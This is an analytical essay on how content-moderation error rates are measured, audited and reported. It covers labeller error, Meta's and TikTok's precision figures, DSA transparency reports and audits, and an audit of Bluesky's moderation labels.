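Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that earlier research on bias in moderation also missed groups, since it concentrated on women and people of colour and mostly disregarded others, such as people with disabilities. They used more than five million queries to test five moderation services that companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft sell to other websites. The services often treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate.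 They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, the category the woman's video belongs to, and missed hate speech that avoided slurs and obvious keywords.

Test collections like these usefully supplement random samples because a tester can run a thousand reclaimed slurs through a system even if people rarely post them. The result shows a weakness in the system, but not how many users lose posts because of it. The services that Hartmann and colleagues tested also differ from the large platforms' own systems, and models have improved since.

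Even a correct precision figure for every group would not show whether one group loses more of its innocent posts than another. If two groups each publish 100,000 posts, and the software removes 1,000 from the first and 5,000 from the second, with 10% of the removals wrong in both, precision is 90% for each group. Yet the second group has lost 500 innocent posts and the first only 100. To see this difference, the platform must also compare how much each group posts and how much of it is harmless.

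#### Arabic on Facebook

The best-known example of unequal error comes from internal Facebook documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. York and McSherry open their 2026 article with a "jarring statistic" from these documents about mistakes by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The figure appears to be 77%, but an Associated Press story that ran as MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes that number to human moderators, who, according to an internal report, flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time".

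The denominator is unclear as well. Taken literally, the sentence means that moderators flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts they saw. It seems more likely that 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless, which would put precision at 23%. Either way, the figure shouldn't count as a measurement of Facebook's software alone. The documents separately criticise the software for producing "a lot of false positives" in the Middle East.

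According to MPR News, Facebook found that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were wrong, though users choose which takedowns to appeal, so these may not be typical. The University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict* (2025) describes an analysis of almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the violence of 2021, more than half of which should have stayed up. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of deleted posts, so these may not be typical either. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's conduct in 2021 and found "unintentional bias" with different effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR as also blaming "a lack of oversight at Meta" for serious policy errors.

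A global average could easily have hidden these errors. If removals of Arabic posts for terrorism made up 0.5% of all removals and 77% of them were wrong, compared with 10% of other removals, the overall error rate would have been 10.3%.

### When the labellers are wrong

So far the people who check the sample have always been right. Suppose instead that they misjudge 5% of the items, in both directions, and that the platform's true precision is 90%. They confirm 95% of the correct removals and wrongly confirm 5% of the mistaken ones:

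$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

Measured precision is 86%, so the error rate appears to be 14% instead of 10%. A larger sample would narrow the range around this estimate but would not correct it.

Five per cent is a fairly modest assumption, given that researchers disputed 10 to 15% of the labels in two widely used collections of comments. With errors of 5% each way, a system that made no mistakes would score only 95%, so such labellers could not measure TikTok's 97.6% accuracy. If the company uses samples of this kind, either its labellers do better or they tend to err in favour of the original decision.

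The second possibility is worrying because labellers know that the platform removed the items they are checking. If they wrongly reject only 2% of the correct removals but let 40% of the mistaken ones pass, a true precision of 90% would be measured as 92%. Automation bias would affect the measurement just as it affects a moderator's daily work, making the system look better than it is.

Platforms can correct for label error if they know its size. Let $r$ be the share of violating items that labellers recognise and $f$ the share of harmless items they wrongly call violating. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

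$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{r - f}$$

In the first example this gives (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 90%. Finding $r$ and $f$ is difficult. Pinterest has policy experts label a reference set and has people check a random part of each day's sample.

Label error distorts estimates of prevalence even more, because almost everything in the sample is harmless. If true prevalence is 0.1% and labellers recognise 90% of violations but wrongly flag one in a thousand views of harmless content, measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure.

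#### More labellers and better labellers

Having three people vote helps a lot if they make their mistakes independently. If each labeller is wrong 5% of the time, the majority would be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases, and a true precision of 90% would be measured as 89.4%. In practice, people tend to misjudge the same ironic or ambiguous posts, so the gain is smaller. When Pinterest compared human reviewers with its experts, a majority of three scored about three points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

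One way to find the weak spots is to measure agreement. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, propose Fleiss' kappa for this purpose. If $\bar p$ is the average agreement between reviewers and $\bar p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar p - \bar p_e}{1 - \bar p_e}$$

Chance agreement is high when most answers are the same. If two reviewers each confirm 90% of removals, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the synthetic data that Yang and colleagues used, kappa was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another. A platform with a kappa as low as 0.09 would do better to rewrite the question than to hire more labellers.

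Yang and colleagues also suggest comparing reviewers who can see an earlier decision with reviewers who can't. For removals, a platform could mix in posts that the software left up and hide the software's decisions. If labellers then judge that more of the removed posts should have stayed up, the measured precision was partly due to labellers deferring to the software.

Labellers may also be worst at judging the small groups that stratified sampling is supposed to protect. MPR News reports that most of Facebook's Arabic moderators were Moroccan and struggled with the language's 30 or so dialects. Suppose labellers with the same problem check 370 removals from the dialect group, recognise only 30% of the mistakes and wrongly mark 5% of the correct removals as mistakes. If the true error rate were 40%, the platform would measure 15%, even though it had sampled the right group.

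Language models have a similar weakness. They make it affordable to label thousands of items from every group, but a model that misreads a dialect in the same way as the enforcement system will label that system's mistakes as correct. Pinterest tries to limit this by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. On two policies, a vote of three language models came within two points of a single human reviewer's F1 score. These scores are also averages, so they don't rule out poor performance on a particular dialect.

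### Meta's one in ten

Meta began publishing global precision figures with its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026.

According to the 2025 announcement, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which sounds negligible, but those mistakes made up about one in ten removals. Nightingale, in the Post Millennial, reports the underlying counts, more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* has the same numbers. Combined with the precision figures, these counts imply roughly 490 million removals.

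| Way of describing the mistakes, July–September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals on both platforms | about 52.7 million |
| Per day | about 573,000 |
| As a share of removals | about 11% |
| As a share of everything posted, if that was 200 billion items | about 0.03% |

(Meta speaks of "hundreds of billions" of posts without giving an exact number, so the last row is probably an upper limit.)

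The 0.03% figure is reassuring for someone about to post a holiday photo. For someone whose post has just been removed, the relevant figure is 11%, which is high enough to justify taking their objection seriously. The count matters most to anyone planning complaint reviews.

Instagram's precision appears to have improved substantially. If it rose from 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to 92% by mid-2026, the error rate fell from 13% to 8%, which would mean about six million fewer mistaken removals per quarter if the total number of removals stayed constant. Facebook's precision, reported as "more than 90%" and then "around 91%", may not have changed. Both platforms' figures depend on Meta's labellers and cover most, but not yet all, of its enforcement actions. Outsiders can't recalculate them without the samples.

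#### Fewer mistakes from fewer removals

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the number of mistakes in the US has fallen by more than 75% since the company began its effort against over-enforcement. Particle.news reports that the number of weekly mistakes worldwide has fallen by more than 90% since January 2025.

The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the error rate, so it falls if the platform removes less. Suppose a platform makes 100 million removals with a precision of 80%, and later 20 million with a precision of 90%. Mistakes fall by 90%, from 20 million to two million, while correct removals fall from 80 million to 18 million. The software has improved, but most of the fall in mistakes comes from making fewer removals.

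Social Media Today makes this criticism of Meta, citing a steep decline in its action against bullying and harassment and a drop in the share of that content it found before users reported it. Meta replies, in effect, that prevalence stayed the same in most areas. Prevalence is the right kind of evidence because it includes content the platform left up. But in the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for bullying on Facebook and for nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram.

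Meta attributed those increases largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. That may well be true, and it shows how much labelling can affect the result. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% the following quarter, which Meta again attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflows. An increase of about half, with no change in what users saw, is larger than many of the improvements a platform would want to measure.

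In March 2026 Meta announced another change of labeller, with AI tools helping to measure prevalence in its subsequent reports. The report for the first half of 2026 showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The new way of measuring could account for part of the fall. Labelling the same sample with both methods would separate the two effects.

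### How long a fault lasts

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company's rate of mistakes stayed steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives rose by more than 100% "during a very brief period of the quarter due to a bug". Meta doesn't say how long the period was or what kind of content the bug affected.

The length matters because the harm from a fault depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If $V$ is the number of removals per day, $e$ the error rate and $T$ the number of days until someone detects the fault and stops it, the number of wrongful removals is

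$$H = V \times e \times T$$

Meta's third-quarter figures give a rough idea of scale. If the usual number of mistakes was about 573,000 a day across both platforms and the bug doubled it, the bug would have added about 573,000 mistakes a day.

| Duration of the fault | Extra wrongful removals | Increase in the quarter's total |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 24,000 | 0.05% |
| One day | 573,000 | 1.1% |
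| Three days | 1.7 million | 3.3% |
| One week | 4.0 million | 7.6% |

Quarterly precision is a poor way to detect such faults. Even if the system had made twice as many mistakes for a full week, the quarter's error rate would have risen only from 10.8% to about 11.5%, and the figure would have come months too late to help anyone.

Frequent small samples are much better for detecting sudden faults. Suppose a platform checks 100 random removals a day, of which ten are normally wrong, and raises an alarm when it finds 17 or more errors. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the platform has about a four in five chance of noticing on the first day. While the rate stays at 10%, it will get a false alarm about once every 50 days. It might notice a fault within hours from a sudden rise in complaints, since a change in the number of complaints can be informative even when their success rate isn't.

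Someone also has to be there to act on the warning. According to Dupré, one Meta employee told the Guardian about repeatedly trying to contact teams about an issue, then finding that the company had disbanded those teams.

#### Slow changes

Drift, a change in a system's error rate without any change to the software, is harder to detect than a bug. It can happen because people start using new slang, a war changes what they post about, or abusers learn to avoid certain words. To distinguish an error rate of 11% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence, a platform needs a sample of about 14,700 items from before the change and another of the same size from after it. At 100 items a day, each sample takes nearly five months to collect.

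Pinterest labels far more, between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policies that Dobi and colleagues describe. It averages the results over seven days to reduce noise, and alerts an employee when the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount. If $h$ is the daily margin and $\theta$ the usual prevalence, the smallest relative change it can reliably detect from one week to another is about

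$$0.76 \times \frac{h}{\theta}$$

With a daily margin of 10% of the usual prevalence, a weekly change of 7.6% would therefore be detectable. Pinterest's own limits are between 5 and 6.5%. Averaging makes short spikes harder to see, since a figure that doubles for a single day raises the seven-day average by only 14%.

In many policy areas, however, Dobi and colleagues found that the daily fluctuations come less from sampling than from shifting topics and inconsistent labelling. Collecting more labels fixes neither problem. When an alert goes off, Pinterest relabels the same items and asks experts to check those that most influence the estimate, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the labelling model for a change on the platform. This is sensible, but $T$ keeps growing while the experts check.

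With the same daily effort applied to removals, a platform would label 3,460 of them a day and could detect a rise in its error rate from 10% to about 10.8% within a week or two. The extra mistakes affecting the dialect group would still not trigger the alarm, because they add only 0.15 points to the error rate.

Random sampling also takes longer to reveal a fault that affects only a small group. Suppose a platform makes a million removals a day and checks 100 of them at random. If a fault doubles the error rate for everyone, from 10% to 20%, the platform will probably notice within a day, after 100,000 extra wrongful removals. If the fault affects only the dialect group, which has 5,000 removals a day, it causes 500 extra wrongful removals a day. But the sample includes only about one of the group's removals every two days, so collecting 100 takes about 200 days. By then the fault has also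 caused 100,000 extra wrongful removals, all in a group one two-hundredth the size. A separate daily sample of 100 from the group would probably have revealed the fault within a day, after 500 extra wrongful removals.

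## Outside audits and public reporting

When a platform measures its own mistakes, it draws the sample, trains the labellers and chooses which results to publish. Meta's precision figures and TikTok's 97.6% figure depend on the companies' own checks. If monitoring afterwards is the only feasible oversight, as Dietrich argues, someone outside the company has to be able to check that monitoring.

The DSA gives outsiders four kinds of evidence, which the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes.

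| Evidence | Legal basis | Who can use it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Articles 15, 24 and 42 | Everyone | Totals, staffing, and the accuracy and error rate of automated tools |
| Database of statements of reasons | Articles 17 and 24 | Everyone | One entry per decision, without the content |
| Internal data | Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Data needed to study risks and the platform's response to them |
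| Audits | Article 37 | The auditor, and the public in a published version | A yearly verdict on each of the platform's duties |

Most services report once a year. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months. Only these platforms and search engines of the same size need an audit.

The database holds the same kind of reasons a platform must send to the affected user. The entry for the woman's video would give the date, the type of rule and whether software had found the video and decided to remove it. Since it wouldn't include the video, it would look just like the entry for genuine racist abuse. Millions of such entries can show how much a platform removes, how fast and on what grounds, but not how many removals were wrong.

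### The first comparable reports

Until recently, each platform reported in its own format. A common template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports using it were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the template's categories match those in the database, so anyone can check the reports against the database.

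In May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues compared the database entries of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube with the platforms' reports. They collected all 630 million entries that the platforms had filed for the second half of 2025. They looked at user numbers, filing delays, automation, actions the platforms took on their own initiative and actions that followed outside notices. They found defects in both the entries and the reports of all eight platforms.

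Some reported figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Other figures conflict with the platforms' own database entries. YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative actions on user content but filed about 170,000 matching entries, Snapchat reported 19.8 million but filed 690,000, and X reported 20.9 million but filed none. On a five-point scale, the researchers gave X 4.67 for its report and 1.00 for its database entries. They suspect that separate teams produce the two.

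The entries on automation are especially unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because it usually acted on the day the content appeared. This matters because there is no other public record of whether a person took part in a particular decision.

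Entries also arrive late. The law requires platforms to file without undue delay, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. Someone using the database to watch for a sudden jump in TikTok's removals would typically notice it about two and a half weeks after it began.

#### Accuracy figures that don't compare

The new template asks for the accuracy (the share of items judged correctly), precision and recall of automated moderation. If the three figures come from the same test, they also imply how much of the test material broke a rule. Let $A$ be accuracy, $P$ precision, $R$ recall and $v$ the violating share. Missed violations make up $v(1-R)$ of the items and false alarms $vR(1/P-1)$. Together they must equal $1-A$, so

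$$v = \frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them. The last column applies the formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
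| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% (impossible) |

TikTok's recall is far higher than Facebook's, but the two companies probably tested different kinds of content. TikTok's three figures are consistent with each other only if 96% of the tested items broke a rule, while the company removes about 0.5% of uploaded videos. It probably tested content that had already been flagged. If so, the 93.8% leaves out every violation that wasn't flagged. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary posts, nearly all of them harmless, which may have been a harder test.

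Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same test. They may be averages over different systems or countries. YouTube's recall would mean its software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations, which is hard to reconcile with the amount it removes. The figure may reflect an error or an unusual definition.

Precision is the most useful of the three measures for someone whose post has disappeared, but even precision depends on what the platform counted. Facebook and Instagram reported precision of 96% and 97%, while Meta's worldwide figures for part of the same period were above 90% and 87%. Both pairs could be correct, because the higher figures cover only automated moderation in the EU.

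Article 42 requires these figures for each official language of the EU's member states, which could in principle expose some unequal treatment that an average hides. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, so a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German posts. Even full compliance wouldn't show how well the software handles Arabic, because Arabic isn't an official language of any member state.

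### Checking Instagram against itself

Outsiders can check a platform's figures for inconsistencies without seeing any of its content. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) borrowed this idea from financial auditing and checked whether Instagram's totals matched their parts, its disclosures agreed with each other, and its figures made sense over time.

Instagram's first DSA report listed 76.3 million content removals. Named categories, such as hate speech and nudity, accounted for 4.9 million, and the other 94% fell under "other violations" without explanation. By the fourth report, the unexplained share had fallen to around 2%. Total removals had also fallen, to 6.8 million, without an explanation, so readers can't tell whether Instagram removed less or counted differently.

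The number of closed accounts differed between the reports and the database.

| Instagram accounts closed | In the report | In the database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second report | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 6.3 million more in the report |
| Third report | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 5.4 million more in the report |
| Fourth report | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 5.3 million more in the database |

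Part of the gap may come from wording, since Instagram refers to account "terminations" in one source and "restrictions" in the other. That difference matters considerably to people trying to get an account back. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram's auditor had already pointed out that the company lacked a fully standardised way to reconcile the two sources.

A mismatch between two disclosed figures shows that at least one is wrong or that they measure different things. Agreement shows much less, because the figures would also match if Instagram closed 100,000 accounts by mistake and recorded all of them in both disclosures.

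### An error rate made of appeals

Sekwenz and colleagues also found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4%. Without a shared definition, the two percentages could measure quite different things, so they don't show that Instagram's software was six times worse.

Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000,000 posts, 150,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal only 5% of the wrongful removals, or 7,500, and the platform grants 6,000 of those appeals. Users who did break a rule file another 12,500, and the platform rejects all of these appeals.

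| How the platform calculates its error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of all removals | 0.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 30% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all removals, from a random sample | 15% |

The first method understates the software's error rate by a factor of 25. It also gives the platform a reason to discourage complaints. If the company hides the appeal button and half as many people appeal, its reported error rate falls to 0.3%, although the software makes as many mistakes as before. A company that explains its decisions clearly and helps people appeal will look worse.

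*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy on the research site DSA Observatory, argues for publishing precision and recall. Davy, a former data scientist in a company's trust and safety team, distinguishes operational metrics, which count what a system did, from evaluation metrics, which require a person to judge whether it was right. He gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that at least some of the extra removals were unjustified, though appeals can't show how many.

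Platforms can estimate how many of their removals were mistaken, including those nobody appealed, by checking a sample. In 2019 an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall, and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally.

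Davy traces the DSA's weak metrics to the way the EU chose them. In a 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies what their voluntary reports already contained, and the law's final list closely resembles the options in that questionnaire. The new template partly meets his demand because it includes precision and recall, but only for automated tools. TikTok's and Facebook's figures also show that a recall figure means little unless the platform explains which content it tested.

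### Samples for outsiders to judge

Someone independent has to look at the removed posts to find out whether the removals were right. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Doing Audits Right?* that audits should rest on samples of actual content. They distinguish samples taken before the platform has moderated anything, which cover everything people tried to post, from samples taken afterwards, which cover only what was left up.

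Most outside research uses samples taken after moderation because no others are available. These samples can reveal missed violations but not wrongful removals, since removed posts are no longer there to sample. With a sample taken before moderation, an auditor could judge each post without knowing the platform's decision, then look up that decision. This would uncover both kinds of error.

The second half of the proposal is legal content analysis, in which people assess each sampled item against the law or the platform's terms. The sample has to fit the risk being studied. A study of election falsehoods would need posts from the right country and weeks, and a study of hate speech would need enough posts from each targeted group. Such an audit would still have the labelling errors that affect a platform's own measurements, but the labellers would not work for the company whose decisions they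 check.

Researchers could in principle do much of this themselves under Article 40. National regulators can approve researchers who belong to a research institution, are independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The platform then has to give them internal data for research on risks to society or on the measures against those risks. With a random sample of deleted posts, a team could properly carry out the analysis that was not possible in the study of some 450 deleted Arabic posts.

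Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose a two-stage check. The first stage compares a platform's reports with the database, as Trujillo and colleagues later did. In the second, software uses the platform's real data to classify the moderated content, works out what entry each decision should have, and flags any difference from the entry the platform filed. This would expose missing and misleading entries, but it would be less reliable for wrongful removals, because the checking software might make the same mistakes as the platform's software on ironic or quoted posts.

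Tessa and colleagues report that researchers seeking data have faced request forms that were hard to find, narrow eligibility criteria, and slow, vague answers. The EU has since adopted detailed rules for access to internal data and opened a portal for applications, but Davy expects it will be some time before anyone knows what researchers can learn from this access.

### Bluesky's open log

Bluesky, which has about 40 million users, publishes its posts and its moderation decisions as open data streams. Outsiders can therefore draw both samples that *Doing Audits Right?* describes, at least for content still online. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, September 2026) is an audit based on 10.7 million labels that the company attached to posts in 2025. A label such as "porn" or "rude" usually hides a post or puts a warning in front of it.

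The researchers used labelling speed to estimate how much of the labelling was automated. Half of the "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post, which only software could manage at that volume. The median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", which suggests that people were involved. Bluesky's transparency report confirmed most of this. It also showed that speed can mislead, because labels for sexual drawings took a median of almost 11 days although Bluesky listed none of them as manual. This was apparently because moderators mostly applied them after users had appealed against a different label.

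The full audit shows why the earlier comparison of Bluesky's 83.7% precision with TikTok's 97.6% was unfair to Bluesky. The team tested 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels, although Bluesky had applied "porn" 7.4 million times and "self-harm" about 10,000 times. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky applied it raises precision to about 95%.

| Label | Times applied | Precision in the sample |
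|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7.4 million | 100% |
| Sexual | 2.2 million | 86% |
| Rude | 220,000 | 51% |
| Intolerant | 38,000 | 67% |
| Threat | 12,000 | 89% |

The researchers disagreed with nearly half of the "rude" labels, though this is not visible in the weighted average. Overall, labels that Bluesky applies mainly by software had a precision of 90%, compared with 76% for labels that involve more human work, which cover the harder categories. The researchers also judged replies without seeing the surrounding conversation, and 97% of the "rude" posts in the sample were replies. A remark that looks harmless alone can be abusive in context, and the reverse is also true.

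To estimate recall, the team judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones. Bluesky had labelled six of these, or 22%, but with so few unsafe posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. All six carried labels that software normally applies. Bluesky had missed every unsafe post in the categories that depend on moderators, because moderators mostly see what users report.

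Because Bluesky had published its moderation code, the researchers could also look for the reasons it missed unsafe images. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier and then applies published rules to the scores, for example adding the "self-harm" label at 0.96 or above. The team took 336 labelled images, found a similar unlabelled one for each, and identified 36 unsafe images that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave high scores in categories for which Bluesky had written no rule. An engineer could act on these findings much more easily than on a recall figure, though Bluesky may have changed its rules since it published the code in 2024.

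The audit has a gap on wrongful removals. Singh and colleagues could retrieve the content for only 10.7 million of 15.7 million post labels, partly because users or the platform had deleted posts. Their precision test also left out the label for takedowns. Open logs are therefore better for checking warnings and missed violations than for checking whether a deleted post should have stayed up. An outsider can check deletions only if somebody keeps the deleted content and lets the outsider examine it.

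### Who pays the auditor

Auditors under Article 37 have much better access than the public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) entitles them to the platform's data, including personal data, and to its systems, staff and premises. They may draw samples, but the samples must be representative and the auditors must justify their size. The platform must not interfere. The regulation's preamble suggests that auditors test algorithmic systems, for instance by independently reproducing their accuracy figures. An auditor could therefore take a fresh sample of TikTok's removals and check whether 97.6% of them were correct.

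*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the 19 first-round audit reports published in late 2024. Most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, and few systematically compared the transparency reports with the database.

The audits uncovered problems, and only Wikipedia's was free of substantive remarks or exceptions. Zalando's auditor recalculated the company's figures with the company's own method and got different results. X's auditor found that X had left out the error rates of its automated systems, which Article 15 requires. LinkedIn had documented its reporting systems so poorly that its auditor couldn't reach a conclusion on the report.

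Other audit results are less reassuring. X's auditor found it compliant with the duty to file statements of reasons, although Trujillo and colleagues describe serious faults in X's entries dating back to the start of the database. The same auditor approved X's data access for researchers while the Commission was accusing X of breaking the rule on such access. For both Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no verdict on 14 obligations because the Commission was already investigating them.

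The platform chooses and pays its auditor. Ernst & Young conducted nine of the 19 audits, including those of Meta and Google. According to Zornetta, the law bars an auditor from having sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, taking a fee that depends on the result or staying for more than ten years in a row. But the platform checks whether a firm meets these conditions, and the firm may also audit the platform's financial accounts. None of the rules removes an auditor's interest in being hired again the next year. Having a regulator select the auditor and bill the platform would remove most of that interest.

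The choice of standards may matter even more. Auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies, which one critic quoted by Zornetta compares to giving them an "answer key". During the consultation, large audit firms objected that without common criteria the results would be hard to compare and the auditors' independence might suffer. If a platform's benchmark is a precision of 85% and the auditor measures 88%, the auditor can remark that the benchmark is too low, but the verdict is still "positive with comments", even though 12 in 100 removals were wrong.

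#### What a finding can compel

If the auditor gives a negative verdict on even one duty, its overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations is also negative. The platform then has one month to write a report on how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and explains what it will do instead. The auditor cannot order a change, restore a post or compensate anyone.

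The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.2 billion, far more than the estimated €660,000 for half a year of lost out-of-court disputes. But the Commission first has to establish a breach, and the DSA sets no minimum precision. A platform that truthfully reports that 10% of its removals are wrong has met its reporting duty. The Commission would have to argue that the mistakes violate another duty, such as the one to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. A persistent failure in one language or dialect might qualify, but someone would have to measure it first.

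Audits are also slow. The first audit report can arrive up to a year after the start of the period it covers, and the platform has another three months to publish it. If a fault begins on the first day of that period, the public may not read about it for 15 months.

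## From a finding to a correction: what being in command requires

An auditor can report that a platform deletes too many harmless posts in one language, but only the platform can change the software. The European expert group's definition of human-in-command covers deciding when and how to use a system as well as overseeing what it does. A team that measures errors every day but can't change anything is therefore monitoring the system without being in command of it.

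Dietrich takes a more concrete list of powers from the EU AI Act. People who oversee a high-risk system should be able to spot malfunctions, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it altogether. The Act doesn't classify moderation on social networks as high-risk, which Dietrich wants to change, but the list is a good starting point. The table below extends the list and applies it to software that keeps deleting videos like the woman's, where people quote racist abuse to condemn it.

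| Power | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to deploy | Keep the old system until the new one passes a test on quoted abuse | The old system's mistakes continue |
| Change the threshold | Delete automatically only above 0.98, so that her video (0.96) goes to a moderator | Moderators get many more cases of every kind |
| Narrow the task | Let software delete threats but leave slurs to moderators | Real abuse stays up longer |
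| Change the consequence | Put a warning on the video or rank it lower | She still loses viewers and may not know why |
| Pause | Stop automatic deletion under this rule | Real abuse stays up unless moderators take over |
| Retrain | Add examples of quoted abuse to the training data | It takes time and can cause new mistakes |
| Restore | Find the videos already deleted and put them back | Most of the audience has gone |

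Dietrich counts the choice of consequences as an advantage of steering the whole system, because the traditional human rights view covers only whether a post should stay up or be removed. According to the Oversight Board's 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, Meta now also warns users who are about to publish something that may break a rule, so they can edit it first. This is a milder measure than ranking posts lower. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered such a warning over 12 weeks in 2023.

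People in command can also make things worse. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza under four of its policies. The Oversight Board says this reduced the risk of missing violations but led to drastic removal of harmless posts. One was a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. Software removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review.

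### From an alert to a repaired post

Suppose a daily sample shows that software is deleting too many videos that quote abuse. Several steps have to follow before that finding helps anyone, and each can go wrong. The times in this example are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | What can go wrong | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A sample or a run of successful appeals points to a fault | Nobody measures the affected group | 1 |
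| Owner | A team takes responsibility for the fault | The alert reaches people who can't fix it, or a team that no longer exists | 14 |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a remedy | Nobody wants the blame for abuse that stays up | 5 |
| Change | Engineers alter the system | They correct one post and leave the cause in place | 3 |
| Re-measurement | People check fresh samples, including other groups | The change has moved the mistakes elsewhere | 7 |
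| Repair | The platform restores posts and cancels penalties | Only people who complained get anything back | 10 |

If the fault causes 1,000 wrongful removals a day until engineers change the system on day 23, it causes 23,000 in total. Detecting it in half a day would prevent 500 of them, while finding an owner in one day instead of 14 would prevent 13,000. A platform with good measurements may therefore gain more from clear responsibilities than from larger samples.

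Pausing the rule on the day of the alert would prevent 22,000 wrongful removals. But if the rule also correctly deletes 4,000 posts a day, a 22-day pause would leave 88,000 abusive posts online unless moderators removed them. Pauses are easier to justify when they cover something narrow, such as a single image.

Re-measurement matters because a correction can cause more mistakes than it prevents. The earlier example had a dialect group with 5,000 removals, 40% of them wrong, among a million removals in total. Suppose retraining cuts the group's error rate to 10%, which prevents 1,500 wrongful removals, but raises the rate for everyone else from 10% to 10.3%. That adds almost 3,000 wrongful removals, and a random sample of 3,460 couldn't reliably detect the increase. Engineers can find it more easily by running both versions on the same labelled posts and examining the cases where they disagree.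 Someone then has to decide whether ending a fourfold disadvantage for one group justifies more mistakes overall, because no sample can settle that question.

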